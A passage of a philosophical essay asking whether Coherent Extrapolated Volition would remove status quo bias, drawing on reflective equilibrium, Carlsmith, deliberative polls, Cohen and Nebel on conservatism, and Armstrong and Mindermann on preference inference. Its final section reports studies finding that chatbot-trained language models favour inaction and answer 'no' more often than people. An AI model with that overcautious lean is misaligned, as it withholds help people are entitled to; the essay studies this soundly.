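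To reach a wide equilibrium, the neighbour would have to consider the research on existence bias and longevity bias. But Knight emphasises that principles and theories affect the result only if the person finds them convincing. If her standard of proof is too high, she can consider the research carefully without changing her view.

Rawls's precaution of discarding judgements in which people have little confidence could make this worse. Knight describes someone with far-right commitments who still feels a hesitant attraction to equality and liberty. Discarding the hesitant judgements would remove the ones most likely to moderate the rest. The poor man is also hesitant in his suspicion that rich people wrote the rules, but firm in his belief that the system is fair. An AI trying to predict what he would think if he knew more would do better to keep the suspicion, since further facts might confirm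 it.

A more helpful rule comes from the philosopher Norman Daniels, who required background theories to have some support apart from the judgements they help to justify. Suppose the neighbour defends Wednesday closing with the theory that long-lasting rules usually serve a town well. If she believes the theory only because rules such as Wednesday closing seem sensible to her, she is arguing in a circle. CEV has no explicit rule against this, but a year of thought might let her notice the circle. Daniels's rule would also apply to someone who favoured new things for equally circular reasons.

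Some attachment to one's starting beliefs may be necessary. Baumberger and Brun argue that a reflective equilibrium has to balance a "conservative" pull from people's initial commitments against a "progressive" pull from their goals as inquirers. They also require enough of the resulting commitments to have some credibility independent of how well they fit together, because otherwise people could reach a consistent position by dropping whatever was inconvenient. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, which defends a modified form of the method, adds that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so people have to appeal to human judgement somewhere. Starting from the current self is therefore hard to avoid, even though that self may be biased.

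### Choosing which self to trust

Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, raises a further problem for any theory that defines what is valuable for you as what an idealised version of you would value. The many ways to idealise a person may produce people with different values. If a machine had the goal of making paperclips written into its code, you could increase its knowledge and check that its goal had not changed. Humans have no such written goal, so nobody can check in this way whether idealisation has clarified a person's values or replaced them.

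Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no false statements or logical errors. Before reading it, you might call it brainwashing, but afterwards you would say it had opened your eyes. The neighbour's case could be similar. If she spent years living in other towns, she might lose a bias towards her own town, or she might lose an attachment that had been worth keeping, and either way she might later be glad of the change.

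One solution is to let people's present attitudes decide how the AI should idealise them. Carlsmith gives "more the people we wished we were" as an example, but he asks why a wish about one's desires should outrank the desires themselves. It is easy to side with Fred's wish to stop hating, but in other cases the clause would remove too much. A young man who has moved to the capital might be ashamed of missing his village, because his new friends find it provincial, and wish he cared about it less. The AI would side with that wish and might remove a love that he would have valued if he had made different friends.

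A person's present attitudes toward the procedure itself can also be mistaken. Carlsmith points out that some people would choose a process of reflection that fixed their beliefs early and left them permanently ignorant. Someone with a strong status quo bias might well prefer such a process because it would protect the views she already had.

Another solution is to let the idealised self judge the process that produced her. Carlsmith rejects this because "self-ratification is too cheap". If someone brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips, you would approve of the brainwashing because it made you care about what you now think is important. The idealised self's approval is therefore poor evidence that extrapolation has corrected her bias. In the numerical model, the neighbour who loses her bias and the neighbour who keeps it could both be satisfied with how they got there.

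Carlsmith thinks different idealisations might still agree on a lot. For example, hardly any plausible version of him would devote his life to eating bricks. Such agreement could rule out some terrible outcomes, but it helps less with status quo bias, because an extrapolated person could keep too high a standard for change and still have otherwise sensible values. Many of the plausible versions might therefore share the bias.

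A commenter on *On the limits of idealized values* suggests proceeding in small steps, each of which the previous self approves. People could start with obvious improvements, such as removing the risk of extinction, and trust their later selves to choose the next step better than they could. Carlsmith finds this reasonable, and it resembles Yudkowsky's climb from the foothills. This approach would prevent the brainwashing, because people would refuse a step towards it, but it would also let a biased person refuse the first step away from her bias. The commenter acknowledges that even the early steps involve value judgements and could change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

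Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has the final word, and that people must partly choose who to become. A friend worried that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could simply reject that self's values. Yudkowsky builds something similar into CEV, because the AI is supposed to change its rules now if people would predictably scream at the result later. But people who kept their status quo bias would have little reason to scream, because the result would match what they expected, such as shops closing on Wednesday afternoon.

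## Growing up together and agreeing: what happens to a bias that everyone shares

Someone with a status quo bias may not object to her own extrapolation, but other people might object for her. A visitor from a town where the shops never close could ask the neighbour why they should close on Wednesdays. CEV's clause "had grown up farther together" adds other people's influence to the prediction, and its coherence requirement lets the AI act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. Both should help with mistakes that only some people make. Status quo bias is a harder case because most people seem to have it.

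Yudkowsky includes social influence partly to make the prediction more accurate and partly to capture the social forces that make people nicer. He doesn't want to include every social force, and suggests that CEV might not search out "the most appealing trash-talk TV show". But a community can become much kinder over the years without anyone questioning its customs, such as closing the shops on Wednesdays.

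### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose 10,000 people judge how good an existing arrangement is. Each person's error combines a shared bias of 1 point in the arrangement's favour with a random part that has a standard deviation of 5 points. The random part makes any one person's answer unreliable, but if we average the answers of *n* people, its standard deviation shrinks to 5/√*n*, which is 0.5 for 100 people and 0.05 for 10,000. The average of all 10,000 answers is almost certainly between 0.9 and 1.1 points too high. With eight billion people, the random part would practically vanish, but the average would still be 1 point too high.

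Yudkowsky expects the AI to predict the behaviour of a whole population more reliably than that of any one person. He imagines it being 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on something. The AI could predict people's answers this precisely even if they were all making the same mistake.

Whether people share a bias depends partly on what it is about. British drivers may find it natural to keep left and French drivers to keep right, so their preferences conflict. Yudkowsky similarly argues that the wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other cancel out, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up like the light in a laser. Attachments to local customs would mostly cancel out too, but an attachment to ageing would add up because people age in every country.

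Yudkowsky defines coherence in CEV as strong agreement among many people whose wishes are clear and predictable, without strong disagreement from others. Random errors therefore appear as disagreement, which makes the AI less likely to act, rather than canceling out as they would in an average.

This makes a shared bias look more convincing as the other errors disappear. Suppose keeping the arrangement in the example is really no better or worse than changing it. With the errors above, about 58 per cent of people would favour keeping it. If more knowledge and thought cut the random errors to a tenth of their size but left the shared point unchanged, about 98 per cent would favour keeping it. The AI would find near-unanimity where there had been a dispute, even though the bias had not grown.

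Yudkowsky would let the AI extrapolate further if people's wishes did not cohere at first. A shared bias could end the extrapolation too early, because people would agree before they had corrected the bias.

### When one person notices

People who talk to one another can do more than average their opinions, because anyone who notices a shared mistake can point it out. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, reviewed studies that compared groups with individuals and found that neither was consistently more biased. Their theoretical analysis suggests that whether groups are more biased than individuals depends most of all on how the group reaches its judgement.

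Group decisions can amplify a shared bias or correct it, as two invented cases show. Suppose 60 per cent of people approve of a practice when they think it is old, and 50 per cent when they think it is new. If groups of five decide by majority vote, 68 per cent of groups will approve of the "old" practice and 50 per cent of the "new" one. The supposed age now makes a difference of 18 percentage points instead of 10, although nobody has changed their mind. Suppose instead that one person in five would notice the influence of age and could always convince the others. About 67 per cent of groups would include at least one such person and so correct the mistake, even though most individuals would miss it.

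The social clause could remove status quo bias if growing up together worked like the second case. A few people who noticed the bias would have fifty simulated years to persuade everyone else. But they would need an argument that others accept once they hear it, as people accept a correction to a sum. The neighbour might hear the argument and still insist that a change requires strong reasons.

Experiments suggest that groups do not correct biases their members share. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022) reports three large group experiments on several biases that can make foreign policy more aggressive, including a willingness to take risks to avoid a loss. Groups were just as susceptible as individuals. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, says in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea that groups are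 a panacea.

Collins reports in the course notes *Group deliberation* that groups are also more prone than individuals to continue a project because of past spending. He adds that group discussions give too much weight to information everyone already has. CEV would reduce this second problem because the AI could give everyone the same information.

### Whether discussion loosens old attachments

Deliberative polls are a better small-scale model of growing up together. The organisers gather a sample of the public, let them discuss an issue in small groups and question experts, and compare their opinions before and after. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* describes the aim as showing what the entire public would think under good conditions. *Deliberative Distortions* comes even closer to CEV, since it describes deliberation as moving people towards the views they would hold with unlimited information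 and thought.

These events can make people more open to change. In June 2025, America in One Room held one in Philadelphia about election law. According to Votebeat (2025), partisan voters changed their views on proposed reforms after talking to people who disagreed with them and questioning experts. At an earlier American event, Republican support for online voter registration rose from 30 to 48 per cent over a weekend, but three months later it was 38 per cent, having lost more than half of the gain.

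Good arguments seem to account for part of such changes. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found that when people get stuck on whether a contested reform could work, a well-chosen example from elsewhere helps. It shows them that the alternative already exists somewhere, so they are no longer comparing the present arrangement with a mere idea. This method would work for school hours but not for ageing, because no country could provide an example of life without it.

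It is hard to say how much of this is a reduction in status quo bias. Deliberative polls don't assign the status quo at random, so people may support a reform because they have learned about it, while still holding it to a higher standard than the status quo. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher et al., 2025) also warns that there is little causal evidence on citizens' assemblies, a related format, and that most studies can't rule out differences in who chooses to take part as an explanation for their results.

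Discussion also tends to push like-minded people toward a more extreme version of the view they started with, an effect psychologists call group polarization. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* gives the example of a scale where five means "fifty-fifty", six "more probable than not" and seven "overwhelmingly likely". A group whose median answer is six before discussion will usually settle on seven, while a group that starts at three will usually settle on two. Even American federal judges vote more ideologically when they sit with judges appointed by a president of the same party. According to Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, researchers first noticed groups becoming more willing to take risks and only later recognised the broader pattern.

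If most people in the neighbour's town mildly favour Wednesday closing, talking about it could therefore make them favour it strongly. Deliberative polls reduce this danger by mixing people with different views. Growing up together with all of humanity would mix views on local customs in a similar way, because most people alive have never heard of Wednesday closing. But a room with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats may still think alike about ageing, and a shared wish to see their society as fair would give them another reason to agree.

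### The status quo after fifty years

If the AI extrapolates a thirty-year-old for fifty years, he will have spent most of his life in the simulation. By then, he may be used to arrangements that differ from today's.

Research on technology suggests that people's idea of what is normal depends on when they were born. *The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022) reports four studies with 2,454 people in total. In one, people read about aerogel, an extremely light material that few of them knew. Some read that it was invented 15 years before they were born, and others that it was invented 15 years after. Those who read the earlier date thought aerogel had a better effect on society. The difference was small, at a quarter of a standard deviation, and a simple preference for older things might explain it, since the dates were thirty years apart. But in the other three studies, which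 looked at real technologies, people's age when a technology was invented strongly predicted their attitude towards it.

The aerogel result did not replicate when Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher*, repeated the experiment with 396 people. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 1.15 with the earlier date and 1.04 with the later one, a difference that could easily be chance. Seventy participants already knew about aerogel and may not have believed the date, but excluding them and those who got the date wrong changed little. The results are compatible with no effect or with one as large as the original. The case for a personal baseline therefore rests mostly on the correlations.

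A larger survey found a similar pattern. Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, gave 1,500 American adults a list of technologies and social changes and asked which were corrupting the young. Seventy-three per cent chose social media, 5 per cent chose radio and 2 per cent chose novels, though radio and novels had both alarmed earlier generations. On average, people were 56 per cent more likely to consider something corrupting if they had not grown up with it. The researchers compared each person's answers about different items, so the result doesn't just reflect older people's greater pessimism. It also held among the 63 participants with doctorates.

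Some of this may be reasonable. A woman who watched television as a child and came to no harm has evidence about television that her grandfather lacked. The survey can't distinguish between what she learned from experience and what she merely got used to.

If childhood fixes the baseline, the thirty-year-old might still judge everything by the world of his youth after fifty more years. But other research suggests that adults adjust, sometimes very quickly. The psychologist Kristin Laurin surveyed Americans before Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 and again in the days after it. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that their attitudes towards his presidency became more positive once it had begun, even among people who had preferred another candidate. According to the Association's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, attitudes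 improved whether or not people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion. Laurin also surveyed 248 smokers in Ontario about a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Once the ban was in force, they remembered smoking less in those places than they had originally reported.

People can adjust more gradually too. In the focus groups described in *Am I representative (of my age)?*, older participants no longer thought of refrigerators and washing machines as technology.

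*The innovation bias* gives another reason not to assume that people always prefer what they have. It reports four preregistered experiments that tracked people's hand movements as they chose between, for example, a car and a self-driving car. Their movements leaned towards the newer option, though this measures immediate attraction to a product, not a judgement about what is good for society.

The effect of fifty years also depends on what world the extrapolated people live in, which Yudkowsky leaves open. He points out that CEV's own decisions would shape the future it predicts, and says he is still working out how to avoid this circularity. If the simulated schools start at eight throughout, the parents will have had another fifty years to get used to that time.

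If the simulated world changes, the bias may shift to favour the new arrangement. Suppose a bus company changes its timetable in the tenth simulated year, and schools start at nine instead of eight from then on. By the fiftieth year, parents think nine o'clock is obviously right. The AI might then move real schools to nine because of a timetable change that happened only in the simulation. The parents would no longer be attached to eight o'clock, but they would still favour whatever they are used to. The mistake would also be harder to notice, because it would look like a wish for reform.

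The clause "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" offers some protection against status quo bias. The AI could predict many possible histories in which schools start at different times by accident. If parents favoured nine o'clock in some and ten in others, the AI would find that their wishes depended on chance, and would leave the options open. That would remove a good deal of accidental attachment, but not attachment to things that stay the same in every history, such as ageing, if the simulated people age as we do. While the AI leaves the options open, real schools will keep starting at eight unless people change the hour themselves.

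### A rule that makes change harder

CEV could favour existing arrangements even if nobody had status quo bias. Yudkowsky's 2004 text says that the initial dynamic should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no,'" and that blocking an action should take less agreement than carrying one out.

He illustrates this with cheesecake. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't encourage people today to fill their lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If the prediction is wrong, protecting some cheesecakes does little harm compared with reorganising everyone's life around them.

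Yudkowsky also thinks that preventing one narrow outcome needs less agreement than steering humanity towards one, because prevention leaves people free to choose among the other outcomes. Arbital argues that even a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals should be able to prevent it if most people would gain little from hurting them.

These are reasons for a powerful AI to be careful with uncertain predictions, and none of them depends on present arrangements being good. The rule can also work against an existing practice. If our future selves would be horrified by chimpanzees in cages, their objection is a "no" that the AI should listen to carefully. But when a change would require the AI to act, the rule makes the result depend on the starting point.

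Suppose the AI needs 80 per cent agreement to act, a figure Yudkowsky doesn't give. After perfect extrapolation, 70 per cent of people want to end ageing and 30 per cent want to keep it. None of them is biased; they weigh the benefits and harms differently. The AI doesn't act, so people go on ageing. Now suppose the same people live in a world where nobody has ever aged. Their opinions are the same, so only 30 per cent want to introduce ageing, and the AI again doesn't act, which leaves them without ageing.

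Debiasing each person would not change this result, because none of them is biased. The designers would have to change the rule instead. If people did have status quo bias, the two effects would add up, because each person would demand strong reasons for a change and the AI would then require unusually broad agreement.

Yudkowsky already doubted this and other rules about agreement when he published the paper, because he feared they would put "too much inertia in the system". Compromise was his main example. If every change to the rules requires a compromise, people who want to abolish that requirement must first compromise on how to abolish it. He concluded that a sufficiently strong win might need to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely.

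Yudkowsky's withdrawal is only partial, because he would still allow such rules in the initial dynamic if they didn't make that dynamic too hard to replace. It also concerns changes to CEV's own procedure more than changes to things like ageing. Arbital's later version still has the AI act only to the extent that most extrapolated people would want the same things. Yudkowsky also doesn't say how strong a win would have to be, so it is unclear whether the 70 per cent who want to end ageing could change the rule that stops them.

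## Telling a bias from a value

The example of the vote on ageing stipulated that nobody was biased. A real AI could not assume this. If a woman still wanted people to age after learning more and thinking longer, the AI would have to work out whether she was making a mistake. Asking whether CEV corrects her presupposes that she is mistaken. Some philosophers think people can be right to favour a thing because it exists, and if so, an extrapolation that removed every such preference would lose something of value.

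### Cohen's defence of existing value

Suppose someone offers to destroy the *Mona Lisa* and replace it with a slightly better painting. If only the amount of value in the world mattered, we should accept. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought we have a reason to refuse. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. On his view, accepting would treat the painting as a mere container for value, exchangeable for any fuller one.

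In a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that includes Cohen's essay, Ralf Bader distinguishes three reasons for this attitude. A thing can matter as the particular valuable thing it is, as the *Mona Lisa* does, or because of its relationship to someone, as a worn family table does. The third is that we should accept some things as given, without trying to improve them. A good enough replacement can outweigh these reasons.

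Cohen's attitude is not existence bias, because he starts with something already good and can admit that the replacement would be a better painting. The people who enjoyed a chocolate more because they thought the brand was old were judging its taste, and his principle doesn't excuse that mistake. The students who demanded stronger reasons for changing a degree requirement are a closer match, because they didn't think the existing requirement was better. But a requirement of 32 credit hours is hardly worth cherishing, so the principle doesn't support them either.

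Some of Cohen's cases may not need a special principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who only wants the best outcome can count a thing's history as part of its value. A new painting lacks the *Mona Lisa*'s five centuries of history, so it may not be more valuable. However, Sass also finds it intuitive that we have stronger reason to preserve some valuable things, especially historic ones, than to create more of them.

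### Nebel's argument

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), the philosopher Jacob Nebel uses Cohen's principle to argue that status quo bias is sometimes rational. Nebel defines the bias more broadly than usual. The preference must depend on the thing's being the status quo, but the person can also have other reasons for it, and it need not be a mistake. A good sign of the bias is that the person would lose the preference if she learned that what she preferred was not the status quo.

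He then asks which theory of reasons could justify criticizing the bias. On subjective theories, our reasons to prefer something ultimately come from our own preferences, while on objective theories they come from the features of the thing itself. A subjective theorist can't say that the status quo is simply not worth preferring, but she can require preferences to be informed and not arbitrary.

The first requirement, which is close to CEV's method, is to consider what a person would prefer if she had full information, thought clearly and understood perfectly how to get what she wants. Nebel agrees that information may help in some cases, such as when people keep a low-paying job partly because they don't know what another would be like. But experimenters have also found the bias in cases that missing information doesn't seem to explain, so he thinks we don't have enough evidence to say that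 information would remove it. He doesn't show that the bias would remain, and he doesn't consider anything like fifty years of further growth.

A subjective theorist could stipulate that the idealised person doesn't know which option is the status quo. This would remove the bias, but only by assuming that the status quo is irrelevant, which is the point in dispute. Nebel compares this to telling someone that her love of coffee is irrational because idealised people, by stipulation, don't drink coffee. A debiasing step in CEV would also need a justification that doesn't assume the status quo is irrelevant.

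The second requirement rules out arbitrary preferences. Derek Parfit's example is a man who wants to avoid pain on every day except future Tuesdays. It is hard to explain why this preference is arbitrary without saying that pain is bad on Tuesdays too, which would be an objective reason. Calling "on a Tuesday" an artificial category doesn't seem to be enough, because a woman whose greatest aim is to count negatively charged particles uses a natural category, and her aim seems just as arbitrary. "Existing now" is also no more artificial than "good for me", and few people think it irrational to prefer an outcome because it is good for oneself.

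Nebel tests the idea with a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, reversing the signs and giving drivers vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left. The explanation can't be that someone originally chose the left on a whim, because today's preference would be no more rational if they had chosen it out of superstition. The better explanation is that driving on the left isn't worth preferring for its own sake, but a subjective theorist can't give that explanation.

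On an objective theory, status quo bias can be a mistake, but some preferences for the status quo may be justified. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job still has reason to wish that the first ones had lived, even if the new ones are no worse. If Cohen is right, valuable things deserve some of this loyalty, and people who prefer to keep them have a real reason to. That reason exists only while the thing does, so their preference depends on the status quo without being a mistake.

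Nebel must also show that a reason to preserve something can make the outcome better, since status quo bias concerns preferences between outcomes. Suppose you could save two drowning strangers only by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. Nebel finds it plausible that the world in which you let the strangers drown is better overall, because you act rightly in it. Preserving a valuable thing could improve an outcome in the same way. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test checks whether someone who opposes a change would welcome the opposite change. Someone who opposes both can partly answer the test by pointing out that either change might destroy something of value.

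The argument seems to permit inconsistency, since the same person would prefer the old thing if she had it and the new thing if she had that. Nebel replies, following a common model in economics, that her preferences depend on her starting point, so she never holds both at once. He also suggests, tentatively, that some decisions may need a starting point. A long life with two years of torture seems better than one with four years of slightly milder torture, and we can repeat that step until the suffering is a monthly mosquito bite. Yet the life with mosquito bites doesn't seem worse than the life with two years of torture. If "better than" can be circular in this way, we may have to compare each option with what we have now.

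The argument could also justify preferences that people form by talking themselves into liking what they are stuck with. The philosopher Dale Dorsey describes Erin, who fails as a dancer, becomes a painter, and then adjusts her preferences to avoid regret. Dorsey thinks her new preference does not make the painter's life better for her, because which life is better should not depend on which is more likely to happen. Nebel finds this principle too strong. Whether the United States would be better off with metric units depends on which units it uses now, because switching would be expensive. He would judge each preference by what is preferred. A wife who has come to prefer being dominated is mistaken because domination is bad for her, whether or not it is the status quo.

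That answer would also let an AI reject the poor man's acceptance of the distribution of wealth, if the distribution is unjust. But the AI would need a standard of justice, and Yudkowsky designed CEV so that the programmers would not have to supply one.

Nebel doesn't defend most cases of status quo bias, and he doubts that Coca-Cola's original recipe is valuable enough for his argument to justify the outcry when the company withdrew it in 1985. Cohen's principle gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm. When something valuable comes with injustice, as the pyramids did with slavery in ancient Egypt, Nebel thinks the injustice usually matters more. He also warns that people may give the principle too much weight, or use it to rationalise their bias.

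Nebel's argument depends on Cohen's principle, but he offers no new defence of it. The philosophers Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu suspect that the principle itself expresses status quo bias. Nebel suspects this too, but doesn't think it counts against the principle. A critic could go further and say that we refuse to exchange the *Mona Lisa* only because losses feel larger than gains, and that Nebel's argument therefore defends a mistake.

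Even so, he leaves supporters of a separate debiasing step with a problem. If what is good depends only on what people would want after idealisation, a preference that survives idealisation isn't an error. It may be an error if some things are worth preferring regardless of what anyone wants, but then the designers need to know which existing things people are right to keep.

### When age is only evidence

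People can also defend the status quo by treating a thing's survival as evidence that it works, even if nobody can explain how. They need not think that existing things deserve loyalty. Janhonen (2023), in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, argues that our unease about change evolved because familiar behaviour rarely leads to catastrophe, while untried behaviour has unforeseeable effects. The reason for a custom may become clear only after someone has abolished it. Janhonen therefore doubts that people who want to keep things as they are should always have to justify themselves.

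Inferring from a rule's age that it works well can be sound. Suppose half of all new rules work well, and that good rules have a 60 per cent chance of lasting a century and bad ones have a 20 per cent chance. Out of 100 new rules, 30 good ones and 10 bad ones will last on average. Someone who knows only that a rule is a century old should therefore be 75 per cent confident that it works well. But if the AI tells her that this rule works badly, its age should no longer reassure her.

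The evidential defence should therefore weaken as the AI learns more under the "knew more" clause, though a custom's age should still get a little weight while the AI knows only some of the custom's indirect effects. Janhonen might reply that the wisdom of old patterns lies in their broad influence and need not show up case by case. But broad influence is also a fact about the world, so an AI that knew all of a custom's indirect effects would not need to consider its age.

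Cohen's defence should not fade in this way. Someone who values an old painting for itself may value it more after learning its history. The two defences and the bias lead to different patterns, which an AI could look for in its model of a person:

| | Age as evidence | Cohen's loyalty to valuable things | Status quo bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learns all the effects of the old thing and its replacement | The preference disappears if the replacement is better | The preference can remain | The preference can remain |
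| The thing has no value of its own, like the side of the road people drive on | She prefers it until she knows the effects | She has no preference for it | She prefers it anyway |
| The replacement had been in place all along | She prefers the replacement until she knows the effects | She prefers the replacement, if it is valuable | She prefers the replacement |

This weakens one way of detecting the bias. An AI could predict what the neighbour would have thought of Wednesday closing if the shops had always stayed open. If her view reversed, that would not prove she was biased, because a person with Cohen's attitude would also have become loyal to whatever valuable thing she grew up with.

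The traffic genie provides a better test. If the neighbour would still prefer driving on the left when changing sides involved no expense or disruption and she knew all the effects, Cohen's principle could not explain her preference. But even if she passed this test, she might be free of bias about traffic and still be twice as loyal to the old market square as it deserves.

### One vote, two explanations

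Separating values from biases is even harder if the AI can see only what people do. Suppose a village council offers to replace an old wooden bridge with a steel one. Clara rates the wooden bridge 4 points as a bridge and the steel one 5, but she votes to keep the wooden one.

Perhaps Clara values existing things, so keeping the wooden bridge is worth 2 points more to her because it is already there. Keeping it is then worth 6 points and replacing it 5, so she has voted for what she wants. Or perhaps she only wants the best bridge, but whenever she compares options, she mistakenly adds 2 points to the one already in place. In that case she wants the steel bridge and has voted against it.

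More votes would not show which explanation is right, because Clara would vote the same way under either one. She would accept a bridge worth 7 points if the council offered it. If the steel bridge had been there first, it would get the extra 2 points and she would keep it. But an AI designed to help her should keep the wooden bridge if she values existing things and replace it if she is biased. Choosing the wrong explanation would leave her 1 point worse off in either case.

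Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove much more generally that a person's behaviour is compatible with her wanting anything. They describe her by a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. Her policy *π* is what she would do in every possible situation. An AI that knows *π* has to find a pair for which *p*(*R*) = *π*. For any reward function, some planner produces *π*, since a planner could ignore the person's wants and always output *π*. Whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

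Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does.
- She is perfectly rational, and in each situation she wants to do exactly what she does.
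- She is perfectly irrational, and always does the opposite of what she wants.

Each of these explanations requires only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A correct explanation must also reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. It is probably longer, because it has to include how strong each of her biases is. And if we reverse both the wants and the planner in the correct explanation, we get one of almost the same length in which she wants the opposite. Clara's program needs a line that adds 2 points for whatever is already there, and the program is about as short whether that line is in her wants or in her planner.

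Parts of this argument are informal. The result about simplicity depends on using a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the correct explanation is complex. But they need only the simpler point that an AI must start with some assumptions about what people want or how they reason, because observation can't supply them. They call these normative assumptions. People routinely agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions.

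### Reading the mind instead of the behaviour

CEV does not have to rely on behaviour, because the AI works from a model of the person's mind. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game between Alice and Bob to show how this could help. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob is playing with great confidence. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, judge from his confidence that she will lose, and want to flatter him by losing. Her action is the same in both cases, but an AI could see whether her brain had used the cards or Bob's behaviour to estimate her chances.

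The AI would also need to identify which activity in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob. For Clara, it would need to determine whether the thought "the bridge is already there" is part of what she cares about or part of how she compares options. If her brain has no clear boundary between the two, someone would have to decide where to draw one, and that decision is also a normative assumption.

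Under CEV, the AI can instead decide by predicting what Clara would say after learning about both explanations and thinking them over. The extra 2 points are a bias if she would disown them, and a value if she would stand by them because she loves the bridge. This solves the problem if her verdict on reflection has the authority to settle it, which is a normative assumption. CEV's clauses are largely assumptions of this kind. The theorem therefore means that no amount of data could confirm that the designers chose the right clauses, though it doesn't refute CEV.

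Reflection is also a less definite authority than it sounds. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with participants about which answer to a puzzle about risk was rational, and some changed their minds. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people's judgements of their own rationality depend on how someone presents the question. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but would want to see them all the time if it did. Most of us would trust Bob's original preference. But if the AI showed him something worthwhile instead, we might trust his later one, even though the mathematics would be the same. Similarly, the AI may not be able to work out which Clara to believe from a formal description of her reflections.

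### Biases in the machine

The AI could also have biases of its own and mistake them for Clara's. If it tended to favour leaving things alone, its prediction of what Clara wants could include a status quo bias even if she had none.

Language models are currently the best-studied systems that predict what people would choose, though they do not carry out CEV. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) holds that a model standing in for people should show their biases about as often as they do. This is a sensible standard for the start of an extrapolation, because a model without Clara's biases would be a model of someone else. The same standard requires that the AI add no biases of its own.

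Several models seem to add a bias towards inaction. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better outcome, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it required doing nothing.

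The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, this tendency ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points across four models, compared with 4.6 for people.

Both biases seem to come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. As Dolan (2025) explains in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the researchers compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases. Neither appeared in the version without chatbot training or in Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. This is mildly reassuring for CEV, because its AI would have to predict people rather than please them. But the comparison covers only one family of models.

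Newer models still show the pattern to some degree. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, you hit a deer with your car, and your friend can end its suffering. In the first version, you are asked whether you will tell your friend to kill it. In the second, your friend is about to kill it, and you are asked whether you will stop him. Someone who answers "no" both times lets the deer live in the first case and die in the second, apparently just to avoid acting.

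The eight models in the main test did this in between 6 and 55 per cent of the dilemmas. Larger models did it less often than smaller ones from the same family. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49 to 11 per cent. In a further test, the rates were 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 12 per cent for Grok 4.3 and 25 per cent for GLM-4.6. These figures are higher than for ordinary dilemmas because the researchers selected cases on which simulated philosophers disagreed. With a random selection, the average for the eight models was 17 per cent instead of 30.

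The design is also ambiguous because inaction always corresponds to the answer "no". A model that tends to answer "no" regardless of the question would look biased towards inaction. Cheung and colleagues had tried to separate these two tendencies, but Lee and colleagues can't.

A bias towards inaction also differs from status quo bias. *CogBias* (2026), a study of biases in language models, groups the two together but cites psychology experiments that distinguish them. If your friend is about to kill the deer, doing nothing allows the status quo to change. A model that avoids acting would protect the wooden bridge if the council needed a vote to replace it, but would let it be replaced if the builders were already on their way.

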